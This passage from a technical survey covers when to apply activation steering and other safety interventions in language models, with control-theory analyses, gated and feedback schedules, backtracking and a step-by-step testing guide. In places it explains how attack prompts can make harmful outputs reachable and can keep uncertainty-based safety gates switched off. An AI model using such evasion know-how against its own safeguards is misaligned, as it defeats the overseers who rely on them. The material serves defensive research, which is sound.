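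For small Δ, a +1 step multiplies the odds of the strong mode by about e^(4Δ), and a −1 step divides them by the same amount. In the strong mode, the probability of a +1 step exceeds that of a −1 step by 2Δ, so the log odds grow by about 8Δ² per step on average. The number of steps needed to reach a given level of confidence is therefore proportional to 1/Δ² and doesn't depend on the length of the whole solution. Starting from even odds, the average log odds reach the equivalent of 99 to 1 after about 14 steps with Δ = 0.2 and about 57 steps with Δ = 0.1. Under the theorem's stricter standard, with ε = 0.01, the window ends at about 124 steps with Δ = 0.2 and 495 steps with Δ = 0.1, provided that A is larger than the number of steps in each case.

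Both examples can apply to refusals. A chat model that opens with "I cannot" fits the first example, with a window a few tokens wide. GPT-OSS-20B looks more like the second, because it settled on refusing gradually during its reasoning. A single intervention is less likely to be enough in a wide window, because many later steps can still counteract its effect.

### Testing the window theory

In a controlled test, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fill in five blanks, choosing between two words for each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". The theory predicts that the chance of reproducing the original answers will jump wherever the text first reveals a choice. With 10,000 samples, the jumps came at the predicted tokens. This confirms the theory where the deciding word is obvious, but in most safety settings that word is hard to find.

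They also cut chains of thought from three models on seven reasoning benchmarks, using 400 questions per benchmark and 100 new endings at each cut. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of the original answer rose by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, windows appeared in 42.2% of Llama's responses, 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen-2.5's. Responses with a window were less accurate on every benchmark, by 3 to 73 percentage points.

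Part of that gap follows from the definition. The final answer's probability can rise by more than 0.5 only if it was below 0.5 just before, and answers that start out unlikely are more often wrong. The result does not show that sudden decisions cause mistakes.

The theory also led to a detector that flags attack prompts by how much more probable a response is in the harmful mode than overall. Across five kinds of attack, its detection rate was 5–10 times its false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 1%, that ratio would mean catching only 5–10% of attacks, too few to rely on.

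### What a prompt can make a model write

A window shows where a response normally becomes committed, but it gives little information about what a determined operator or attacker could still achieve. Two papers from 2023 studied this as a reachability problem, with the prompt as the input.

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) describe a language model as a random system whose state is the last C tokens, where C is its context length. At a high enough temperature, the model has some chance of producing any sequence, so showing that it can reach a particular result means little. They therefore call a model controllable only if some input makes the desired result almost certain. They consider only meaningful text and treat sentences with the same meaning as one.

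They prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for controlling the last few tokens of a conversation. The necessary condition is that, whatever the most recent tokens are, changing the earlier ones can produce every possible next output. The sufficient condition is much stronger, requiring that changing a single position, with everything else fixed, produces every possible output, each from exactly one input. Real text doesn't meet the sufficient condition, since replacing "big" with "large" in a question often leaves the answer unchanged.

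Soatto and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots are controllable rests on postulates about well-trained models, which they did not derive from any actual network. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), which applies proportional–integral–derivative control to steering, likewise notes that early controllability proofs depend on strong assumptions. Soatto and colleagues point out that an attacker could use controllability to steer a model towards harmful text, and its designer could use it to steer the model away before it gets there.

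Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured reachability directly in *What's the Magic Word?*. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B.

| Target token | Share reachable with up to ten added tokens |
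|---|---|
| The token that really came next | at least 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | at least 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% (Falcon-7B) |

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four or fewer added tokens. A low probability is therefore poor evidence that an output can't be reached. The percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work.

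For a single attention layer, Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit on what added tokens can do. They split the layer's output without the added tokens into a part that points towards the desired output and a part at right angles to it. If the second part is longer than kγ, no k added tokens of limited size can produce the desired output. The denominator of γ is a sum over all the existing tokens. If those tokens attract equal attention, doubling the existing text halves γ and so doubles the minimum number of added tokens needed. This supports intervening before much text has built up, but the theorem covers only one layer, and a full model has many.

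Neither paper settles when to intervene. Bhargava and colleagues always put the added tokens first and evaluated only the next token. They left longer outputs, including chains of thought, to future work, and those are the cases where a schedule matters.

### Four kinds of time

"Early" can also refer to different things. Amo Alonso and Pavone separate four axes along which a language model changes:

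- The token axis runs across positions, as attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.
- The depth axis runs through the layers.
- The generation axis runs from one decoding step to the next.
- The interaction axis runs from one exchange with a user or a piece of software to the next.

The axes are nested, since each exchange includes a whole generation and each decoding step includes a pass through every layer. A steering vector enters at some layer, reaches later token positions through the cache, and affects the generation axis through the words the model produces. Evidence about which layer is best for intervening therefore doesn't show which decoding step is best.

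How fast an influence fades across tokens depends on the architecture. State-space models carry a fixed-size summary from token to token instead of attending to all earlier text. If each step shrinks the summary by a factor of at most ρ < 1, the influence of a token n positions back is at most proportional to ρⁿ. With ρ = 0.9 and n = 100, ρⁿ is about 0.00003. Attention has no such summary, and for some inputs the influence does not fade with distance at all. Amo Alonso and Pavone reproduce an experiment in which influence faded exponentially in a state-space model and far more slowly with attention. An early intervention is therefore more likely to persist through an attention model's cache than through a state-space model's summary.

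On the interaction axis, an operator can estimate reachability by dividing the feature of interest into Q levels and running J conversations with randomly chosen interventions. If each conversation has probability ε of reaching a given level, all J miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᴶ. The chance of missing any such level is at most δ if Q(1 − ε)ᴶ ≤ δ. For 10 levels, with ε and δ both 5%, this takes 104 conversations. In one test, Gemma3-4B had to write at a requested level of formality and received corrections over five turns. The levels reachable from at least 90% of starting contexts covered barely half the range.

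Such an estimate describes ordinary interventions. Bhargava and colleagues' results suggest that random sampling can miss an output that a deliberate search would find, so an operator shouldn't assume an output is safe from attack just because it wasn't reached in 104 conversations.

Most existing methods also control one axis without accounting for the others. Amo Alonso and Pavone warn that correcting one axis changes the conditions for the rest, and they list coordinating the axes as an open problem. For example, a steering schedule tuned without a system prompt may need retuning when one is added.

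### Where the linear model breaks down

Tokens are discrete, so a small push may change no token at all. For effects that pass through the text, the operator can replace the derivative with a comparison of possible next tokens. Let P(v) and P′(v) be the probabilities of token v without and with a push, and q(v) the probability of a refusal if v comes next. A push lasting one step changes the refusal probability by

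Σ [P′(v) − P(v)] × q(v)

In the earlier example, where steering raised the chance of "Sorry" from 50% to 90%, this gives a rise of about 38 percentage points. The push has to change which token the model chooses, and that choice has to matter. A fork is therefore a poor place to intervene if the push barely affects the choice there.

By the martingale rule, φ is exactly 1 for the average refusal probability, so the best time to intervene is the step at which a push has the largest immediate effect on that probability. Values of φ above or below 1 occur for features of the text itself, such as formality or rudeness.

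Sampling is random too, so the same push can work in one run and fail in the next. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that no ordinary derivative passes through the draw of a token. Reinforcement learning gets around this by using the probability of the whole response, and the same method works for steering. If Y is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and αₜ is the steering strength at position t, then

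change in refusal probability per unit of αₜ = E[Y × ∂ log P(response)/∂αₜ]

An operator could use one set of sampled responses to estimate this at every position, including effects through the cache. But the estimate is noisy and holds only for very weak steering.

The state also grows with every token, whereas the standard formulas assume a state of constant size. Soatto and colleagues keep the size constant by dropping the oldest token, while Bhargava and colleagues let the text grow. If every cached token receives equal attention, adding one token to a text of n tokens multiplies an altered entry's share of attention by n/(n + 1), which is 0.98 at 50 tokens and 0.999 at 1,000. The effect therefore fades more slowly as the text grows, and a constant φ fitted to the first 50 tokens would predict too little influence later on.

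Linear estimates are least reliable at forks, where an operator most needs them. Suppose the next token is either "Sorry", with a 1% chance, or "Sure", and each unit of steering strength raises the logit of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" by one. The slope at zero strength predicts that six units will raise the chance of "Sorry" to about 7%. The true figure is 80%, because the probability rises slowly at first and then steeply. Starting from 50%, the same method would predict 200%. A local estimate can help find candidate positions, but measuring the effect at those positions requires a test at the intended strength.

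### What researchers have measured

The quantity closest to φ for a whole model is the Lyapunov exponent. It measures how fast two almost identical runs move apart:

Λ = (1/K) × ln(distance after K steps / distance at the start)

A positive Λ means small differences grow. A φ of 1.1 gives Λ = 0.095, and a φ of 0.9 gives Λ = −0.105. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), an early error of size δ would grow to roughly δe^(ΛK) over K generated tokens, but nobody has measured this exponent for language models.

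*Chaos in reason* (2026) estimated exponents for how fast a small disturbance grows while a model writes a chain of thought. At first, the disturbed and undisturbed runs chose the same tokens. They differed only in their activations, and that difference could even shrink, giving a negative exponent. Once the runs chose different tokens, the distance between them grew quickly and the exponent became positive. A single average growth rate would hide this change. The estimates also depended on how distance was measured, so they don't supply a single value of φ for a schedule.

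Small differences inside a model can grow without changing the text. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) feeds a continuous blend of tokens back into the model instead of sampling one. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was steered towards hostility, small differences grew by about 10% per step (an exponent of 0.091). Yet over 2,000 steps, the most likely token repeated the same seven-token cycle. Ordinary generation samples actual tokens, so this growth rate may not apply to it.

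*Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Model* (2026) followed nine models over a longer stretch of 1,000 tokens, at nine temperatures and from 1,000 prompts. Distances between the models' internal representations shrank substantially, then fluctuated around a level above zero. These results do not establish that models forget their starting points, because the experimenters had stopped the models from ending their responses and because similar representations do not imply similar text. For example, a refusal and a set of instructions could move closer together by this measure and still be opposite outcomes.

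Linear models have had more success across layers. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) finds that small linear models approximate the local changes from layer to layer better as language models get larger. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses a linear model with different matrices at each layer to calculate steering vectors for the last token. Both papers help choose how to steer across layers within one decoding step, but they don't address which decoding step to steer.

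State-space models come closest to the textbook case when each token is treated as a time step. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) consider them the models whose internal dynamics engineers can analyse most directly. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) works backwards through Mamba, a state-space model, to score a token's influence on all later outputs. This is the adjoint calculation for an objective that includes every later step.

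For attention models, researchers have measured outcome curves and, in a few cases, the effect of pushes at different positions, as He and colleagues did for reasoning. They have not yet computed a Gramian across generated tokens, measured a sensitivity curve for refusals that separates the effect of the text from that of the cache, or measured φ for features such as rudeness or toxicity after steering stops. An operator can estimate this φ without control theory, from the persistence measurements described earlier.

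## Fixed, triggered and feedback schedules compared

An operator who can't predict where the deciding word will appear can use a rule that determines at each token whether to steer. Researchers have compared several such rules with simpler schedules, mostly for steering the tone of the text. In those tests, spreading steering across the response often worked better, while the evidence on refusal and reasoning mostly favours intervening early.

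### Gates, budgets and three families of schedule

With a gate, the steering formula becomes

h′ₜ = hₜ + mₜαv

where mₜ is 1 if the software steers at token t and 0 if it doesn't. The budget p is the share of tokens at which the software may steer. With p = 0.2 and a response of 100 tokens, it can steer about 20 of them, and the gate determines which 20.

A fixed schedule sets the gate without using information about the response. The software might steer every token, only the first m tokens, a random selection, or every token with a strength that fades. Fixed schedules work best when the outcome depends on a known position, such as the first word of a refusal. They are easy to test, and an attacker has no detector to fool. But the same schedule applies to every response, so it disturbs harmless text and can't react when a response turns harmful after the steering has ended.

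A triggered schedule compares a signal at the current token with a threshold and steers only if the signal crosses it. This works well when problems are rare and easy to detect, because most responses need no steering. The most common failure is steering too late, because the signal may become clear only after the model has written the harmful words.

A feedback schedule measures how far the response is from a target and steers more when the gap is larger, often taking recent tokens into account. It suits behaviour that can drift in any sentence. However, it responds only after an error appears, so it can act too late when a single word decides the outcome. It can also overcorrect, steering too much and then too little.

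Both triggered and feedback schedules depend on a signal that tracks the behaviour the operator cares about. Some methods combine the two, intervening only when the signal crosses a threshold and then scaling the strength of the intervention to the size of the problem.

### Random steering and steering the opening

Random steering shows how much of the effect is lost when fewer tokens are steered and those tokens are chosen at random. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered each token with probability p in the base models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic, and continuations of neutral prompts more fearful or sad. In Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Changing the emotion required steering more tokens, with over 75% of the full effect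 reached by p = 0.7.

Steering fewer tokens also did less damage. In Gemma, repetition and perplexity both rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. (Perplexity measures how improbable a separate language model finds the text, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing.)

The team compared random steering with steering the first 32 or 64 tokens of a response as a block. For the block, the software made one random draw per response and steered either the whole block or nothing. At the same nominal p, random steering had a larger effect, but it also steered more tokens. The table compares the two in Gemma by the share of tokens actually steered.

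| Schedule | Tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, p = 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 32 tokens, in 90% of responses | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| Random, p = 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| First 64 tokens, in 90% of responses | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| Random, p = 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

With similar numbers of steered tokens, the opening block did about as well as random steering or slightly better. Random steering reduced toxicity more at smaller budgets, but that comparison puts the block at a disadvantage because the team lowered its budget by leaving more responses entirely unsteered instead of steering a shorter opening in all of them.

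The opening of a response also matters more for reducing toxicity than for adding fear. Steering the first 32 tokens in 90% of responses achieved 87% of the toxicity reduction in the last row but only 28% of the gain in fear, so a fearful tone apparently needs steering for longer.

The best strength depended on the budget too. For fear, it tended to rise as the team steered fewer tokens.

### Two gates that choose their tokens

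In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues, largely the same team, then tested whether choosing tokens with a gate works better than choosing them at random. They again used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with the same three targets. Within each combination of model and target, every schedule used the same steering vector, layer and strength, so only the choice of tokens differed. The vector combined ten sparse-autoencoder features, and they added it at the 16th layer. As safeguards under every schedule, they restored each steered activation to its original length, limited its component along the vector, and penalised repeated tokens.

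Their first gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how well the current activation already matches the desired behaviour:

sₜ = hₜ · u

The vector u is v when the aim is to add a behaviour and −v when the aim is to suppress it, so a higher s is always better. CFP is a triggered schedule that steers when sₜ is at or below a threshold τ, and it uses only the current token.

Their second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a memory. It first rescales s to ŝ, which counts standard deviations above or below the average on calibration prompts. It then calculates

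eₜ = s* − ŝₜ

ēₜ = (1 − β)ēₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κₚeₜ + κᵢēₜ, limited to between 0 and 1

and steers with probability pₜ. Here s* is the target level, e is the current error and ē is a running average of recent errors. The constants κₚ and κᵢ set how strongly the gate responds to each, and p₀ adjusts the overall rate to fit the budget. Engineers call this a proportional–integral controller. The team used κₚ = 1, κᵢ = 0.2 and β = 0.2, so the memory covers roughly the last five tokens.

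For example, suppose p₀ is 0 and the current error is 0.4. If the running average before this token was also 0.4, CLABS steers with probability 0.48. If the average was −0.4, because the text had been better than the target, the probability is about 0.35. CFP would treat the two cases alike.

The team compared these gates with random steering and three other gates. One triggered steering when the model had been uncertain about its latest token, another when that uncertainty had just risen, and the third when the autoencoder could accurately reconstruct the token's activations. The team also ran the models with no steering, with steering at every token, and with a carefully written prompt instead of steering.

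To match the budgets, the researchers adjusted one setting per gate on prompts separate from the test prompts. They kept steering on while doing this because steering changes the activations that some gates read. On the test prompts, every gate steered within four percentage points of its intended share.

### What better choices gained

Each test used 300 prompts, three random seeds and continuations of at most 128 tokens. Success was measured by how much a classifier's score for toxicity, fear or sadness changed compared with no steering. CFP and CLABS had the largest effect of any gate in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of random steering or the uncertainty gates. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS reached 89–92% of the full effect on fear and sadness. At large budgets, the gates had similar effects because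 they all steered almost every token.

To check for side effects, the team gave 200 ordinary instructions to Gemma while steering it away from toxicity. Two judge models compared each steered response with the unsteered one. All rows of the table except the first and last show results with half the tokens steered. A win rate above 50% means the judge preferred the steered responses.

| Schedule | Perplexity | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
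|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | – | – |
| CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Accurate reconstruction | 27.0 | 53.4% | 54.7% |
| High uncertainty | 28.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Rising uncertainty | 29.4 | 50.8% | 55.0% |
| Random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Every token | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |

Text steered with CLABS was almost as fluent as unsteered text, while steering every token nearly doubled the perplexity. Both CLABS and CFP avoid steering tokens that already fit the target.

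Good timing did not make up for an unsuitable target. When the team steered Gemma toward fear instead, the judges preferred the CLABS responses only about 45% of the time at half budget. The text was still fluent, with a perplexity of 25.4 compared with 48.6 for steering every token, but fear is inappropriate in most answers.

A further test measured how much the memory helps. With half the tokens steered and continuations of up to 64 tokens, a constant steering probability lowered Gemma's toxicity score by 0.12. Using only the running average lowered it by 0.15, using only the current error by 0.21, and using both by 0.24. Most of the improvement came from responding to the current token, which CFP also does.

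The memory contributes little, partly because the team gave it a small weight. A lasting error of size 1 eventually raises the steering probability by κₚ + κᵢ, or 1.2. An error that alternates between 1 and −1 changes it by κₚ + κᵢβ/(2 − β), or about 1.02. At these settings, CLABS therefore responds only about 17% more strongly to a lasting error than to an alternating one.

These results come from small base models and passages of a few sentences. The classifiers may also give high scores to texts that merely mention an emotion. For example, one CLABS continuation steered toward fear begins "I'm not a big fan of the word", referring to the word "fear". More importantly for scheduling, the study did not include refusals or a schedule that steers only the first m tokens. It shows that CFP and CLABS choose better than chance, but not whether they beat early steering.

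### When feedback is stable

CLABS changes the activations it measures, so a badly tuned version could keep overcorrecting. Eshraghi and colleagues analysed this with a linear model much like the one-number example in the previous section:

ŝₜ₊₁ = φŝₜ + (1 − φ)b + gmₜ + noise

As before, φ is the share carried over and g is the effect of one push. The new constant b is the level the text settles at without steering. With a = φ − gκₚ, CLABS is stable if

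0 ≤ a < 1 and gκᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β

Suppose φ = 0.8, g = 0.5, κₚ = 0.4, κᵢ = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Both conditions hold, because a = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 is between 0 and 1, and gκᵢ = 0.25 is below 1.8 × 1.6/0.2 = 14.4. Deviations from the steady level shrink by about 31% per token in the long run.

The condition can fail if steering is much stronger than the operator assumed. With g = 2 and κₚ = 1, a is −1.2. Ignoring the memory, an error of 1 would become −1.2 at the next token and 1.44 at the one after. Because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, the real gate would swing between always steering and never steering. Raising α also raises g, so the operator should then check the condition again.

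Stability does not mean that the text reaches the target. The error that remains in the long run is

e = N / (1 − φ + g(κₚ + κᵢ)), with N = (1 − φ)(s* − b) − gp₀

In the stable example, the denominator is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40 without the memory term and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 with it. If the other constants stay the same, the memory term cuts the remaining error by 38%. For instance, with s* = 0.75, b = 0 and p₀ = 0.1, N is 0.10, and the error falls from 0.25 to about 0.15. Some error always remains because the running average gives old errors less and less weight.

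The smaller error comes from more steering. In this example, the memory term raises the share of steered tokens from 20% to about 24%. If the operator lowers p₀ to return to 20%, the advantage disappears, because the long-run average level in the linear model is

b + gp/(1 − φ)

where p is the share of tokens steered. It doesn't matter which tokens they are. Eshraghi and colleagues accept that their formula can't predict which gate will do best at equal budgets, and they attribute the measured differences to steering having more effect at some tokens than at others. The linear model leaves this variation out by treating g as constant. It can help an operator avoid unstable settings, but only experiments can show whether a gate chooses good tokens.

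### Acting when the model is uncertain

Another way to find responsive tokens is to look for places where the model is undecided. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, measured uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Two equally likely next tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, the method multiplies the probability of each leading candidate by exp(cV) and rescales the results. V is a separate model's estimate of how good the response will be if that token comes next, and c sets the strength. The method changes the output probabilities directly, without adding a vector to the activations.

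The effect of such a push depends on how uncertain the next token is. Suppose V is 1 for "Sorry" and −1 for "Sure", with c = 1. If the two words start out equally likely, the chance of "Sorry" rises from 50% to 88%. If "Sorry" starts at 1%, its chance rises only to about 7%. Steering at uncertain tokens therefore changes more words with a push of the same strength.

Hu and colleagues compared entropy with random choice, position in the response and a signal based on attention as ways to choose which tokens to steer, and found entropy the most reliable. In several settings, base versions of Qwen3 with as few as 20% of tokens steered matched or beat the instruction-trained versions on reward model scores. The method takes a lot of compute because the model that supplies V is as large as the language model.

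The uncertainty gates did much worse in Eshraghi and colleagues' comparison, but they acted one token late. Steering at a middle layer has to happen before the model calculates its next-token probabilities, so the gates had to use the entropy from the previous step, when the software had already drawn the uncertain token. Hu and colleagues' method measures the entropy of a token choice and changes that same choice. A delay of one token can be enough to make steering fail, as it did with the tense of "It is snowing," so the poor results do not show that uncertain tokens are bad places to steer.

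A more basic weakness of entropy for safety is that an attack prompt can keep it low. If the prompt makes the model assign 99% probability to starting with "Sure", the gate stays off. A gate based on harmfulness could still turn on the intervention, though the intervention might need to be much stronger.

### Going back before steering

One remedy for late detection is to delete the most recent text. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that does this, called Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB). After each token, probes on selected attention heads estimate the probability that the answer has gone wrong. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software removes the last ten tokens, regenerates them with steering, and keeps steering for the rest of the answer, at a strength proportional to the estimated probability.

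The team tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by giving truthful but uninformative answers.

| Schedule | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5% |
| Triggered, without going back | 62.1% |
| Every token, constant strength | 76.1% |
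| Triggered, going back ten tokens (FASB) | 80.6% |
| FASB with constant strength once triggered | 82.1% |

Without backtracking, triggered steering was worse than no steering. The false statement was already in the text, and steering the model partway through may have produced an answer that was neither true nor useful. Going back ten tokens raised the score by more than 18 points, a larger difference than that between any two of the other schedules. SafeThink also discards an unsafe step before correcting it.

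Scaling the strength to the estimated error did not help on this measure, although it improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 43.0% to 48.7%. FASB raised the share of truthful answers from 66.8% to 93.9% but lowered the share of informative answers from 99.5% to 85.8%.

Ten tokens may cover much of a short factual answer, but a long response could need a longer rewind. An operator who streams text to users would also have to hold back at least as many tokens as the rewind covers.

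### Scaling the push to the problem

Instead of switching steering on and off, the software can adjust its strength at each token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), trained a simple classifier at each layer to estimate the probability q that an activation comes from undesired text. Their method then blends the original and steered activations:

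h′ = (1 − q)h + q × steered(h)

If q is 0.9, the activation moves 90% of the way to its steered value, and if q is 0.05, it moves 5% of the way. Because harmless text stays almost unchanged, the operator can use stronger steering on text that needs it.

Steering Qwen 2.5 7B with an ordinary vector reduced toxicity on the test prompts from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding DSAS, which adjusts the steering strength by degrees, reduced it to 9.8%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 74.2% to 73.0% both with and without DSAS. CAST, an earlier method that switches steering fully on or off, reduced toxicity less than DSAS did, to 11.1%, but kept accuracy at 74.3%.

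The DSAS classifiers needed only 32 toxic and 32 neutral texts for training. They learned from each text's average activation because the individual tokens had no labels. If a classifier learns nothing useful, it returns about 0.5 for every token, so DSAS steers every token at half strength.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, calculate the smallest change that brings an activation into an allowed region. A linear probe with weights w estimates the probability of an unwanted attribute, and the operator sets a limit p on that probability. If the estimate is within the limit, the method does nothing. Otherwise it adds

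θ = w × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − w · h] / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. Suppose w · h is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, the limit is 10%, and ‖w‖² is 4. The logarithm is −2.2, so θ is about −1.05w. Adding it lowers w · h from 2 to −2.2, and the estimated probability is then exactly 10%.

This guarantees the probe's score but not the content of the model's output. Cheng and Amo Alonso used the method to switch models from English to Spanish, treating English as the unwanted attribute. On text like the probe's training data, a language classifier gave Llama-3-8B's output a 98.7% average probability of being Spanish, and Gemma 2 2B's 91.3%. When the prompts contained code, Gemma's average fell to 28.7%. Gemma often wrote in a related language such as French or Portuguese, which suggests that the probe had learned to detect English better than Spanish.

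The method also worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute, and it could then take several tokens to have an effect. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that it is better at preventing a problem than at reversing one. So even a correction of exactly the right size works better when applied early.

Feedback can also run from layer to layer. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* describes ordinary steering as proportional control, in which the correction at each layer is proportional to the average gap between undesired and desired activations. The paper proves that some of this gap can remain however many layers the model has. Proportional–integral–derivative (PID) steering adds two terms:

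u(k) = Kₚr(k) + Kᵢ[r(1) + … + r(k)] + K_d[r(k) − r(k − 1)]

Here r(k) is the gap at layer k and u(k) is the resulting steering vector. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proportional control left a lasting gap. The second term, which accumulates past gaps, brought it close to zero but overshot on the way. The third term, which responds to how fast the gap is changing, reduced the overshoot.

PID steering calculates these vectors in advance from average prompts, so its corrections do not depend on what the model is writing, and it is a fixed schedule across tokens. An operator could combine it with CFP or CLABS, using PID steering to set the vectors at each layer and the other method to choose the tokens.

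### Why tone and refusal favour different schedules

The main difference is how much one early choice determines the rest of the response. Suppose a response has ten sentences, each with an independent 20% chance of containing an insult, and steering lowers that chance to 2% in any sentence where it is active. Steering only the first sentence reduces the chance of at least one insult from 89% to 87%, while steering all ten reduces it to 18%. Real sentences do influence each other, so early steering would help more than this, but a polite opening doesn't commit a model to politeness the way "I can't help with that" commits it to refusing.

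The prompt can also keep counteracting the intervention. In the toxicity tests, the toxic prompt stayed in the context and continued to make similar text more likely. A neutral prompt likewise does nothing to keep the output fearful once steering stops. In a refusal, by contrast, the generated text helps maintain the effect.

The results also depend on how researchers measure success. A toxicity or emotion classifier scores the whole passage, so improving any part of it can improve the score. Researchers usually label a refusal as present or absent, and a response that refuses at the start typically gets the same label whether or not steering continues. Reasoning before answering is similar, because a model that starts to explain a problem usually works through it.

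The kind of model probably contributes too. The base models in the tone experiments lacked the safety training that makes the first few tokens so important in many chat models.

Even within one study, the best schedule varied with the goal. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Hu et al.) found that steering only the first tokens was competitive for safety at small budgets but fell behind on helpfulness. A safe response to a harmful request often depends on how it begins, while helpfulness can depend on choices anywhere in an answer.

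A schedule can sometimes both spread the steering and act early. Scalena and colleagues' adaptive method was not programmed to act early, yet it usually steered most strongly at the first few tokens. A feedback schedule for refusal might do the same. Late checks would still be useful, since Any-Depth Alignment could restore refusals hundreds of tokens into a harmful response.

CLABS could easily miss the start of a refusal. Its running average begins at zero, so the gate has no accumulated signal to act on at the first token. If the model samples "Sure" before the gate acts, later steering has to counteract that word. Starting the running average at a positive value and applying the gate from the last prompt position might help. With β = 0.2, an initial value of 2 would fade to about 0.2 after ten tokens, adding a short period of extra steering before the usual feedback control. Nobody has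 yet compared such a gate with steering only the first m tokens, at the same budget and on refusals in a chat model.

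## Setting and testing a schedule for a safety intervention

An operator has to test candidate schedules on their own model, with the requests it receives. This takes seven steps, and an unexpected result at any step can change the schedule.

### Step 1: name the outcome and when the harm accrues

The operator first needs a definition of harm clear enough that two reviewers who apply it to the same response reach the same answer. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a classifier that scores each token of a response as the model writes it. They judge a response only by its content, so one that opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives a dangerous procedure counts as unsafe. They use the term "onset" for the place where the procedure begins.

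The operator then works out how the harm builds up over a response. Every insult does some harm, so the harm from abuse grows with each abusive token. Instructions may do little harm until they reach the step that makes them work. An agent (a model that runs commands or operates other software) can write thousands of harmless tokens and then do all the damage with one command.

If reviewers often disagree, the operator should rewrite the definition before measuring anything. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors by an early version of their classifier, 19.4% involved a wrong label in the benchmark and 18.1% a disagreement about policy. If reviewers agree that a response is harmful but not on where the harm starts, the operator should measure timing in sentences rather than tokens. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark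 the first unsafe sentence because people rarely agree on the first unsafe token.

### Step 2: measure the outcome curve

Outcome curves for a few dozen responses show where the forks are, and sparse sampling limits the compute required. The operator also needs to know how long after the fork the harmful text begins.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a way to find both points. To label training data, the team sampled continuations after each token of a harmful response. They marked the start of the harm at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline and a judge model found the text so far unsafe by itself. The first condition identifies when a harmful outcome has become likely, and the second identifies when the text already written is harmful.

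Suppose a response becomes likely to be harmful at token 8, but the dangerous procedure begins at token 60. The operator then has 52 tokens to redirect the response before a user could see any harmful text. If the two points nearly coincide, the intervention has to come before the fork, or the software has to hold text back. If the curve is already close to 1 before the first response token, the operator should act on the prompt or the opening.

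### Step 3: sweep the intervention

The operator next varies the start, stop and strength of the intervention to find the shortest and weakest version that takes hold. The operator should check the effect on each request, because averages can be misleading. Braun (2025) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a steering vector can work on average yet have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. For example, a 30-point average rise in refusals could combine a 50-point rise for 70% of harmful requests with a fall of about 17 points for the rest.

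Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences averaged into the vector pointed in similar directions, which the operator can check before the sweep. The tests used 36 sets of two-choice questions, so this check may be less informative for long responses. If the differences do not point in similar directions, or steering moves many requests the wrong way, the operator should change the vector or try a fixed opening before adjusting the timing.

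### Step 4: choose a schedule family

| What the measurements show | Schedule to test first | Result that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Most forks come in the first few tokens, and a short intervention takes hold | Fixed, starting at the last prompt position | Harm returns later in long responses |
| Forks are scattered, and a detector usually raises the alarm before the onset | Triggered, with a short rewind | Most alarms come after the onset |
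| The behaviour can return in any sentence | Feedback, or weak constant steering | The gate steers nearly every token, or the writing gets worse |
| The outcome is almost certain before the response begins | A check on the prompt, or a fixed opening | The model refuses harmless requests on the same topic |

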